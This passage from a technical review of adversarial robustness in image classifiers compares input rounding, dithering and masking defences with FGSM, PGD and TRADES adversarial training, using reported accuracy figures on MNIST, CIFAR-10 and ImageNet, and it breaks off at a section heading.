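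| Fashion-MNIST, adversarially trained, retrained | 0.1 | 86.26% / 71.53% | 86.18% / 69.99% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, retrained | 2/255 | 95.01% / 4.20% | 80.38% / 46.44% | 92.27% / 28.13% | 94.81% / 6.10% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, not retrained | 8/255 | 87.25% / 45.50% | 74.59% / 34.30% | 86.51% / 46.80% | 87.20% / 47.20% |
| GTSRB, ordinary, retrained | 8/255 | 97.35% / 7.83% | 68.70% / 29.60% | 95.39% / 18.47% | 97.43% / 10.02% |
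| GTSRB, adversarially trained, not retrained | 8/255 | 94.11% / 74.34% | 68.43% / 55.55% | 93.08% / 74.46% | 94.02% / 75.45% |
| ImageNet, ordinary, not retrained | 1/255, one step | 94.50% / 27.50% | 50.80% / 24.40% | 88.10% / 30.80% | 94.40% / 27.30% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained, not retrained | 4/255 | 96.40% / 5.20% | 56.20% / 11.90% | 94.00% / 12.90% | 96.40% / 8.40% |

Rounding raises the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 4.20% to 46.44%, but it lowers clean accuracy by almost 15 points, and the attack budget is only 2/255. The adversarially trained network without rounding reaches about the same robust accuracy at four times that budget, with higher clean accuracy. The 46.44% may also be too high, because the attack apparently ran from a single starting point.

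Rounding pixel values adds almost nothing to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Rounding to two levels reduces robust accuracy from 45.50% to 34.30%, and retraining raises it only to 38.32%. With 8 to 32 levels, robust accuracy stays within two points of the unrounded figure, and any gain is so small that errors in BPDA's gradients could account for it. The pattern is the same on traffic signs, even though Chen and colleagues had removed the darkest photographs because they are easier to attack.

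The ImageNet test of the ordinary network is nearly uninformative because the attack took only a single step of 1/255. The network kept 27.50% accuracy with no defence, and a stronger attack would probably have brought that close to zero. The attack on the adversarially trained ImageNet network took ten steps at 4/255. Reducing the images to eight levels raised that network's robust accuracy from 5.20% to 12.90%, but it still misclassified about seven of every eight attacked images.

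The clothing images in Fashion-MNIST contain shades of grey, while MNIST digits are nearly all black and white. The ordinary network retrained on two-level images kept 41.41% accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST, about half the 80.91% that the same procedure gave on MNIST, even though the attack budget was only a third as large.

### Fitting the levels to the data

Evenly spaced levels ignore where the pixel values lie. Chen and colleagues give another one-pixel example, in which the images of one class lie near 0.6 and those of the other near 1. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns both into 1, whereas levels at 0.6 and 1 would keep them apart. They therefore built codebooks, lists of permitted colours drawn from the training images, and replaced each pixel with the nearest colour on the list. They tried two methods:

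- Density estimation counts how often each colour occurs and adds the most frequent one to the list. It then strikes out every colour within a set distance of that one and repeats until the list has $k$ entries.
- The k-medoids algorithm starts from $k$ randomly chosen colours. It swaps one for another whenever the swap reduces the total distance between the pixels and their nearest permitted colours.

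The codebooks showed the same trade-off on CIFAR-10, where allowing more colours raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. With density estimation and retraining, the ordinary network's clean accuracy rose from 81.60% with 10 colours to 89.70% with 50 and 94.40% with 300, while its robust accuracy against perturbations of 2/255 fell from 43.40% to 37.10% and then 20.50%. Plain rounding to two levels per channel, which allows eight colours, had given 80.38% clean and 46.44% robust accuracy. For the adversarially trained network, no codebook raised robust accuracy above 47.11% against perturbations of 8/255.

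On Fashion-MNIST, choosing the two grey levels by k-medoids did help. The retrained ordinary network reached 51.53%, ten points more than with plain rounding, and the adversarially trained network reached 74.32%, almost three points more than without rounding.

Chen and colleagues also worked out when rounding must succeed. Suppose every pixel is a slightly noisy copy of one of $k$ true colours, that these colours lie more than $16\nu$ apart, and that the codebook locates each of them to within $\nu$. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to $5\nu$ then has no more effect than the codebook's own small errors, so the network has to withstand changes of only $\nu$. MNIST roughly fits this description, with black and white as its true colours, but CIFAR-10 does not. Its training images contain about four million distinct colours, and Chen and colleagues saw no separate clusters when they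 plotted them. The colours chosen by density estimation lay along the line of greys, where pixels are most common. These colours represent vivid ones poorly and aren't well separated from each other.

### Counting the images within reach

The two collections also differ in how many different images the network might receive. This total is found by multiplying together the numbers of permitted colours within the attacker's reach at each pixel. For the median MNIST digit with two levels, it is about $2^{47}$. (Chen and colleagues print 47 as the number of images, but in their own formula it is the exponent.) For the median CIFAR-10 image with 300 permitted colours, it is about $300^{276}$, which has more than 680 digits. The total would be similar if each of the 1,024 pixels could take four or five different colours.

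A large number of possible images doesn't prove that one of them is an adversarial example, because a robust network could label them all correctly. But it rules out checking each image, which the certificate for digits requires, and it gives an ordinary network many more chances to make a mistake.

Adversarial training seems to have the same difficulty. When Chen and colleagues adversarially retrained a CIFAR-10 network with 50 permitted colours, robust accuracy reached nearly 100% on the training images but never exceeded 50% on the test images. They suggest that retraining corrects the network's labels for perturbed versions of the training images, which may be quite different from perturbed versions of a new photograph.

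### Pixel values and the difficulty of the task

CIFAR-10's pixel values fill the whole range, unlike MNIST's, and its objects are harder to recognise. To separate these two differences, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed the pixel values while keeping the objects recognisable. They first used a training method that yields a proof of robustness, with a budget of 0.3. The robust error, which is the share of test digits for which the method could not guarantee a correct label, was 3.00% on binarised MNIST and 37.70% on the original.

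The researchers made MNIST greyer by blurring each digit with an averaging filter and keeping the brighter of the original and blurred values at every pixel, which gives the strokes soft edges. They then adversarially trained a new network on each of many versions of the data and attacked it with PGD. The perturbation budget was 0.3.

| MNIST version | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Binarised | 98.1% |
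| Original | 95.1% |
| Smoothed, filter size 2 | 93.0% |
| Size 3 | 91.3% |
| Size 4 | 90.3% |
| Size 5 | 89.6% |
| Size 6 | 87.6% |
| Size 7 | 85.4% |
| Size 8 | 83.1% |

An ordinary network's clean accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.3% throughout, so the digits themselves had hardly become harder to recognise.

For CIFAR-10 they went the other way and pushed the values towards 0 and 1, an operation they call saturation:

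$$\hat{x} = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2} + \frac{1}{2}$$

At $p = 2$ the image is unchanged, and as $p$ approaches infinity the formula becomes binarisation. A pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at $p = 4$ and 0.91 at $p = 16$. Values of $p$ below 2 move pixels towards mid-grey. The attack was ten-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Saturation level $p$ | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, adversarial training |
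|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 1.5 | 94.7% | 83.7% | 38.7% |
| 1.75 | 95.2% | 84.9% | 41.1% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 2.25 | 94.8% | 85.4% | 44.4% |
| 2.5 | 94.8% | 84.8% | 46.4% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 79.9% |
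| 256 | 83.0% | 80.0% | 79.7% |
| Unlimited (binary) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between the original images and level 8, an ordinary network's clean accuracy falls by less than two points, while robust accuracy after adversarial training rises by 35. The objects and labels are the same, so the pixel values must account for most of that rise. At full saturation, the attack lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points, and nearly all the remaining errors come from the task itself, on images the network gets wrong even without an attack. The same network is 99.9% robust on the training images, so it learned those but did not generalise to new photographs as well as a digit classifier does.

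Ding and colleagues found a similar result on Fashion-MNIST when they replaced the pictures with binary edge maps, which show only outlines. This made the task harder, lowering an ordinary network's clean accuracy from 92.7% to 88.3%, but robust accuracy after adversarial training rose from 65.3% to 86.6%. These robust figures presumably use their MNIST budget of 0.3, since they state no other.

It is less clear why pixel values near 0 and 1 help. They leave the attacker less room, since a value already at 0 can only go up, but allowing attacks to go outside the range from 0 to 1 barely changed the results. Pushing values towards 0 and 1 also moves the classes further apart. But when Ding and colleagues rescaled versions of MNIST so that the distance between classes was the same in each, the binarised digits still withstood attack 98.6% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the smoothed ones.

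A defender can't obtain these gains by saturating incoming photographs, because Ding and colleagues' attacker alters the image after the conversion. Every value in a binary image is 0 or 1, so a change of 8/255 leaves it far from the threshold. A real attacker usually alters the photograph before it is converted. At level 8, saturation then amplifies the attack: a mid-grey pixel raised by 8/255 jumps from 0.50 to 0.75. Chen and colleagues tested this order, and their adversarially retrained network with two levels per channel kept 38.32% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 79.7% in Ding and colleagues' last row. The networks and the number of attack steps also differed, but most of the gap probably comes from the order of attack and conversion.

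### Foreground masks and edge maps

Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* that thresholding works on digits because it blanks out the background. If so, a mask that blackens everything except the object should also work on photographs. They tested this with ten steps of PGD at 8/255 on traffic signs and on objects cropped from MS-COCO, a photograph collection that includes object outlines.

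With adversarial training, masks raised robust accuracy from 30.80% to 53.62% on MS-COCO and from 55.25% to 64.57% on traffic signs. (The paper's conclusion gives the traffic-sign gain as 1.7 points, but its results table shows 9.3.) Without adversarial training, masks raised robust accuracy from 18.69% to 38.38% on traffic signs, but only from 2.28% to 3.01% on MS-COCO. Thresholding produces a much larger gain on an ordinary digit classifier, from 0% to about 75%, so removing the background is at best a small part of the explanation.

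Vaishnavi and colleagues describe their gains as an upper bound. The attack could not influence the masks and could change only foreground pixels. In a deployed system, a program would have to find the object in an image the attacker has altered, and the attacker could try to mislead that program too. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) also found that masks help, in tests that included the one-step FGSM attack, and likewise calls its result an upper bound.

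Edge maps are another way to make a photograph binary. The usual tool, the Canny detector, marks places where brightness changes sharply and uses two thresholds to decide which edges to keep. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023), a survey, describes two defences that use edges. One trains the classifier on the edges alone, and the other uses a second network to add texture back. According to the survey, edge features can add robustness but significantly lower accuracy on clean images.

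The thresholds in an edge detector are as vulnerable to attack as those in rounding. *Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise* (2025) applied an edge detector to attacked brain-tumour images and found that noise almost invisible in the image was easier to see in its edge map, so edge extraction evidently did not remove the attack.

*Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) considers an attacker who knows about the edge detector and trains a network to imitate it in order to get a usable gradient. Adversarial images made this way mostly failed once they passed through the real detector, and the paper attributes this to the detector's binary output. The test is weaker than BPDA, which would use the real detector on the forward pass.

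### Noise and dithering

Some later defences keep the rounding but make the result harder to predict. In *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, Zhang and Liang (2019) add random noise to every pixel, then replace each pixel with the nearest of a few colours sampled from the same image, so each photograph has its own codebook. On ImageNet they report three to five times the accuracy of an adversarially trained network under PGD. That baseline is weak, since Chen and colleagues measured only 5.20% for a network of that type. Zhang and Liang also generated their attack images against a smooth version of the whole defence, then transferred them to the real one.

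*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) tested defences with BPDA on 100 ImageNet photographs, averaging over the randomness in those that used it. Defences without randomness, including plain rounding, were fooled by distortions below 0.02 on the paper's $L_2$ scale. Adding randomness to the rounding raised the required distortion to more than 0.025 or 0.035, depending on the amount of noise, but did not remove the adversarial examples.

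Dithering, the technique that lets newspapers print grey with black dots, loses less of the picture than plain rounding. Lo and Patel (2021) used the Floyd–Steinberg version in *Error Diffusion Halftoning Against Adversarial Examples*. It goes through the image pixel by pixel, rounds each value to 0 or 1 and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels not yet processed. A pixel at 0.4 becomes 0, and its error of 0.4 makes its neighbours more likely to become 1, so a uniformly grey area becomes a pattern of dots with about the same average brightness.

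On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Lo and Patel report 60.01% robust accuracy for dithering with adversarial training, compared with 51.15% for adversarial training alone and 47.34% with plain rounding to two levels. Clean accuracy was 84.37%, slightly higher than without dithering. Dithering would largely avoid the dilemma if these figures were reliable, but the attack was BPDA with only five steps and the simplest substitute, $g(x) = x$. This substitute ignores how changing one pixel can alter the rounding of many later ones. Lo and Patel count the attacker's difficulty in estimating gradients as a strength of the defence, but gradient masking causes the same difficulty. Another of their attacks, which multiplies pixel values instead of adding to them, left a dithered network at 88.44%. An ordinarily trained dithered network scores 88.57% on clean images, so this attack probably had very little effect.

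In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) extended the method to more than two levels and applied it to DINOv2, a large pre-trained image network, without retraining it. The table gives classification accuracy at 3/255 against PGD and SIA, two attacks that are not designed around the defence. SIA averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image so that its changes still work after preprocessing.

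| Levels per channel | Clean | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dithering | 94.89% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| 2 | 27.52% | 29.23% | 27.79% |
| 3 | 91.74% | 87.81% | 75.23% |
| 4 | 93.32% | 84.80% | 55.44% |
| 5 | 94.23% | 78.37% | 33.29% |
| 8 | 93.71% | 56.49% | 6.42% |
| 20 | 94.89% | 7.86% | 0.66% |

Both sides of the dilemma appear in these results, and three levels looks like a good compromise. Blurring the dithered image raised the three-level result under SIA to 79.55%. Belousov and colleagues then let the attacker account for the rounding, again by passing gradients through it unchanged, and report a worst case of 77.33% with blur and 69.33% without.

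This adaptive attack was probably too weak to support the claim. As described, it simulates the rounding but not the blur. When it rounded at every step to the same three levels as the defence, accuracy was 89.91%, ten points higher than against an attacker who ignored the defence. Even an undefended network kept 91.61% accuracy against one version of the attack, compared with 0.39% against plain SIA. Knowing about a defence can't make a competent attacker less successful, so the attack's gradients must have misdirected the search.

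The blur's contribution is doubtful for the same reason. In Belousov and colleagues' test, blurring alone kept accuracy at 88.60% under PGD, but the attack was not designed to account for the blur. Lo and Patel tested an ordinary network with blurred inputs against an attack that did account for it, and accuracy fell to 0.20%, though their test also used smaller images and a larger perturbation budget.

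## Adversarial training step by step

Adversarial training changes the network's weights, whereas rounding and dithering change the image before the network receives it. During training, the defender attacks the network and teaches it to give the attacked images their correct labels. The method doesn't depend on pixels being nearly black or white, so it also gives some protection on photographs. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, still count it among the most effective defences, though it lowers accuracy on clean images. The first versions produced networks that seemed robust only because both training and testing used a weak attack.

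### Retraining once on stored examples

The simplest version of adversarial training starts from a trained network. The defender attacks it, collects the images that fool it, gives each its correct label, adds them to the training set and trains the network again. The retrained network will usually classify these images correctly, because it has now seen them with their correct labels. But the attacker can run the same attack on the new weights to look for other images that fool the network.

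The linear classifier with 784 weights of size 0.01 shows how this can happen. With a budget of 0.1, a change that follows the signs of the weights moves the score by 0.784. If retraining reverses the signs of half the weights and keeps their sizes, the stored change raises the score through 392 pixels and lowers it equally through the other 392, so it has no effect. An attacker who follows the new signs moves the score by 0.784 again. A linear classifier could hardly change that much and still recognise digits. However, a deep network has many more ways to fit a fixed set of images while staying just as sensitive to other changes.

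The earliest experiments already used fresh examples. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones and mixed it into the training digits, which brought a small network's error on clean digits below 1.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues generated FGSM examples throughout training and cut the error on FGSM digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Neither figure measures robustness to stronger attacks, since the first is an error rate on clean digits and the second comes from the same one-step attack used in training.

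Mądry and colleagues measured how much testing a network on adversarial examples made against another network can overstate its robustness. They made PGD examples against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and tested an adversarially trained network on them. It classified 86.0% correctly, close to its clean accuracy of 87.3%. When they ran the same seven-step attack on the trained network itself, its accuracy fell to 50.0%. A network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 56.5% of the PGD examples made against the ordinary network and 0.0% of those made against itself.

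### FGSM examples during training

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, brought one-step training to ImageNet with Inception v3, a large network for photographs. At each training step they took $m = 32$ images, replaced $k = 16$ with adversarial versions made against the current weights, and minimised

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{\text{clean}} L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \sum_{\text{adversarial}} L(\theta, x', y)\right).$$

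They set $\lambda$ to 0.3, so each adversarial image counted less than a clean one. Their preferred attack was a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

Training raised accuracy against this attack from 29.5% to 73.9% at $\varepsilon = 16/255$ and lowered clean accuracy by less than a percentage point. But when Kurakin and colleagues split the single step into many small ones, the trained network's accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network. They also tried training on these iterative examples but did not succeed, and suspected that they would need much larger models.

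A network trained on plain FGSM examples classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but 88.7% of FGSM images at 8/255, although an attack should never make a classifier more accurate. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM computes its change from the correct label in one predictable step, so the change carries a trace of that label which the network can learn to recognise. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack or one that did not start from the correct label.

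*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this explanation, because it reports label leaking even when the attack did not use the correct label. It found that a small one-step change sometimes lowered the loss, which would raise accuracy without any hidden trace of the correct label. Under either explanation, a defender should distrust a network that does better on attacked images than on clean ones. But a network can leak labels without showing this pattern. Kurakin and colleagues retested Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits, too few to raise its accuracy above the clean figure.

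A PGD test is a better check. Mądry and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture in three ways and attacked each network at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network looks nearly perfect under the attack it trained on and has no robustness at all against PGD.

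### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that this failure can be sudden. One-step training may build real robustness for a while before accuracy against PGD drops to 0%, even on the training images. They named this catastrophic overfitting.

FGSM finds the most damaging change only if the loss is close to linear across the whole budget. Training on FGSM examples rewards any weights that give a low loss at the one point FGSM reaches. A network can achieve this by becoming robust, or by learning a curved loss surface whose gradient at the original image points towards a harmless change. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that one-step training has this second, degenerate solution. Harmful changes still exist within the budget, and PGD can find them.

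Wong and colleagues largely avoided the collapse by starting FGSM from a random point within the budget. They tested each CIFAR-10 network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts, with a budget of 8/255.

| Training attack | Clean | PGD | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
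| Random start, one step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, one step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, one step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues say that one-step training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. In their CIFAR-10 results, it scores almost five points lower but takes less than a fifth of the training time. On MNIST, the two methods differ by about one point at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Exact verification also proved 96.8% of the digits robust at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training, so the one-step network's robustness is real, at least at that budget.

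It is less clear why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggest that training examples need to cover the whole range of allowed changes, whereas FGSM from the original image moves nearly every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes instead that a random start makes the change smaller, and that a linear approximation is more accurate for smaller changes. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, the average pixel moves by about 6.9/255 if the random start is independent of the gradient's sign. This explanation fits the collapse in the table at a step of 16/255, which moves every pixel to the edge of the budget.

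A random start mainly postpones the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a delay from the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th. At a budget of 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports 22.24% robust accuracy for one-step training with a random start and 30.65% for PGD training. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a few batches of PGD training could restore a network after each collapse, even without random starts. Newer one-step methods still need repairs. Because fast training often reduces robustness, You and Lee change the loss in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* to recover some of it.

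### PGD training as a minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues stated the goal first and derived the method from it. They wanted the weights whose average loss is lowest when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, with the weights fixed, and the minimum outside is the defender's. One-off retraining solves the inner problem once, for weights that soon change, and FGSM training solves it with a poor approximation. PGD training solves it again for every batch, using the strongest gradient attack its designers knew.

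A theorem of Danskin's justifies the weight updates. Let $\delta^*$ be the worst change for the current weights. Under certain smoothness conditions, and if there is only one worst change,

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

Adjusting the weights also shifts the worst change a little, but $\delta^*$ is already at the maximum, so a small shift has almost no effect on the loss. The defender can therefore treat the attacked image as an ordinary training image. Real networks have kinks that violate the theorem's smoothness conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem supports the method but doesn't prove that it works. In practice, Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training.

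One training step goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Attack each image with $K$ steps of PGD of size $\alpha$ from a random starting point, without changing the weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original correct labels, and take its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights, discard the altered images and go on to the next batch.

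Each time an image is reused in training, the attack starts from a new random point and targets the updated weights. Mądry and colleagues therefore saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times per batch.

The MNIST network had two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and one layer of 1,024 units, and was trained with $K = 40$ and the usual budget of 0.3. It was 98.8% accurate on clean images, 93.2% against the attack used in training, 91.8% against 100 steps, and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. The CIFAR-10 network was trained with $K = 7$ and the usual budget of 8/255, and its accuracy fell from 50.0% against seven steps to 45.8% against 20. Stronger attacks lowered accuracy by about four points on both datasets, so accuracy against the training attack is a poor final measure of robustness.

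Adversarial training also requires a larger network than ordinary training. Small MNIST networks trained against PGD gave every digit the same label, although ordinary training produced accurate classifiers with the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% and accuracy against PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%.

### The arithmetic of its cost

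Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch. PGD training computes $K$ gradients for the attack and one for the weights, for a total of $K + 1$. This total is 8 for the CIFAR-10 settings, 41 for the MNIST settings and 2 for one-step training.

Wong and colleagues' timings match this count. Their comparison includes "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019. This method computes the pixel and weight gradients in a single backward pass, so one pass over the data takes about as long as in ordinary training. It trains on the same batch several times in a row and carries the perturbation forward each time so that the attack can strengthen.

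| Method | Gradients per batch | Seconds per pass over the data | Passes to reach 45% robust accuracy | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 1 | 13.08 | 80 | 17.44 |
| One step, random start | 2 | 25.36 | 15 | 6.34 |
| PGD, seven steps | 8 | 104.94 | 10 | 17.49 |

The times per pass are in the ratio 1 : 1.9 : 8.0. Free training saves no time overall here because it needs eight times as many passes as PGD training.

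The number of passes and the size of the network can affect training time more than the attack does. Mądry and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 code takes about 83 hours on Wong and colleagues' hardware, for 205 passes with a different, slower network. Wong and colleagues cut training time to minutes by using lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate (the size of the weight updates) that rises and then falls over a short run. On ImageNet, one-step training took 12 hours on four graphics cards and gave 43% robust accuracy at 2/255 and 30% at 4/255.

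### TRADES

PGD training computes its loss only on attacked images, so it has no setting for the balance between clean accuracy and robustness apart from the attack itself. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds one. Its loss has a term for the clean image and a penalty for how far an attacker can move the network's output:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

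Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of softmax probabilities, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$ measures how much two such lists differ, with zero meaning they are the same. The weight $\beta$ sets how much keeping the output steady counts relative to classifying the clean image correctly.

Suppose there are two classes and the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability. Network A gives the correct label 90% on the clean image and 60% after the worst change, while network B gives it 70% in both cases. A's clean loss is 0.105 and its penalty is 0.226. B's clean loss is 0.357 and its penalty is zero. With $\beta = 1$, A has the lower total, 0.332 against 0.357. With $\beta = 6$, A's total rises to 1.463 and B's stays at 0.357, so training would favour B, which is steadier but less confident on the clean image.

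Unlike ordinary PGD, the attack inside TRADES has to start away from the original image, because the penalty and its gradient are both zero there. It also does not use the correct label. If the network already misclassifies a clean image, the penalty only keeps the output close to that wrong answer, and the first term of the loss has to correct the mistake.

Penalties that keep the output steady under attack still lower clean accuracy, as Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2025) note in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*.

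Networks trained with TRADES can also appear more robust than they are. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that these networks sometimes score far higher against PGD than against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, attributes the gap to gradient masking that depends on $\beta$, the batch size and the learning rate. Since changing $\beta$ can also change how far PGD overstates robustness, a defender should test each trained network with AutoAttack as well.

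### Choosing the settings

The threat model should determine the budget. Kurakin and colleagues found that one-step training with a fixed $\varepsilon$ made the network robust only at that exact size, and they advise drawing a new $\varepsilon$ at random for every image. Mądry and colleagues kept $\varepsilon$ fixed and found that accuracy was equal or better at smaller budgets. The attacks may explain the difference, since one-step examples nearly all lie at the edge of the budget, whereas PGD examples can also lie inside it. Random sizes are therefore a sensible precaution for one-step training and probably unnecessary for PGD. Neither method is likely to give much robustness beyond the training budget, and on MNIST accuracy dropped sharply just above $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

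The steps together must be long enough to reach the edge of the budget. Seven steps of 2/255 can move a pixel 14/255, which is enough from the original value and nearly enough from the opposite edge, 16/255 away. More and smaller steps follow the bends in the loss more closely but increase computation in proportion to their number. With one step, its size is critical. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports no collapse on CIFAR-10 with a step of 4/255 from the original image, and a greater risk with larger steps. PGD with about seven steps is the safer choice when the defender has enough compute, while one-step training is more useful for trying out ideas quickly.

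Early stopping has two uses. During one-step training, the defender can run PGD on a small batch of training images at regular intervals and go back to the last good weights if accuracy collapses. In Wong and colleagues' tests, this rescued a network that would otherwise have had no robustness, but its clean accuracy was only 71% because training had barely begun to converge. The second use is in PGD training, where the check needs images outside the training set because adversarial training overfits much more severely than ordinary training (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*).

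Starting adversarial training from a network already trained on clean images saves attack computations and lets many experiments share one starting point. Kurakin and colleagues delayed adversarial training by up to 40,000 of about 150,000 training steps. Clean accuracy ended within 0.2 points in every case, but the longer delays lowered accuracy against large one-step changes by up to four points. They adopted a delay of 10,000 steps, which made no significant difference. They tested only one-step attacks and partly trained networks, so their results are weak evidence about fine-tuning a fully trained network with PGD adversarial training.

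### The thresholds inside the digit network

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was small enough to inspect weight by weight. The first layer had 32 filters, each of which can combine neighbouring pixels into a new image. After ordinary training, they saw nothing unusual in them. After adversarial training, the network used only three, and each of those had a single weight that was not zero. Such a filter combines nothing and merely rescales the picture. With the step that follows, which replaces negative values with zero, its output for a pixel $x$ is

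$$\max(0, \, ax - b).$$

Training set the constants $a$ and $b$ so that each filter acted as a threshold, and the rest of the network received three copies of the digit, each cut off at a different brightness level. Adversarial training had therefore produced a form of binarisation that nobody had programmed in. A second network, trained from different initial weights, developed the same structure.

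It is binarisation on one side only. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, a black pixel that an attacker raises from 0 to 0.3 still gives an output of 0. A white pixel lowered from 1 to 0.7 changes the output from 0.5 to 0.2, whereas true binarisation would restore the pixel to 1. About 82% of MNIST pixels are nearly black, so one-sided thresholds still shield most of the image.

The thresholds alone do not make a network robust. When Mądry and colleagues tried building these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test digit. Eykholt and colleagues' binarised network, also without adversarial training, kept about 75% accuracy under a stronger test, probably because full binarisation protects the white pixels, which the learned thresholds do not. Adversarial training also changed the network's later layers. The second layer relied on fewer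 connections, and the output layer made some digits harder to predict than others, perhaps because those classes were easier to attack.

The learned thresholds also hinder attacks that measure the size of a change differently. An $L_2$ attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels and push them past the threshold, but the gradient at a black pixel doesn't show which ones to choose. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) found that the network's loss behaves like a step function with these thresholds, and that gradient-free attacks succeeded where gradient attacks had failed. Mądry and colleagues had reported good accuracy against $L_2$ changes as large as 4.5, but they measured it with PGD, so the true accuracy is probably much lower.

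## What adversarial training costs and where it levels off

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from about 46% to about 74% since Mądry and colleagues' first results. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy against AutoAttack or any stronger reported attack. On 2 April 2026, its top network classified 93.68% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. An ordinary network scored 94.78% and 0%. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 87.14% and 44.04%, slightly below the 45.8% they had measured with PGD. The top network dates from 2024, so the record had stood for about two years.

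Robust accuracy is lower on ImageNet, even at half the budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) offers most of its ranked networks for download. On 22 May 2026, the best downloadable ImageNet network scored 78.62% on clean images and 59.68% on images attacked at 4/255. An ordinary ResNet-50, a much smaller network, scored 76.52% and 0%. Even the strongest networks on these lists therefore misclassify about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images and two fifths of attacked ImageNet images.

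### Where the gain came from

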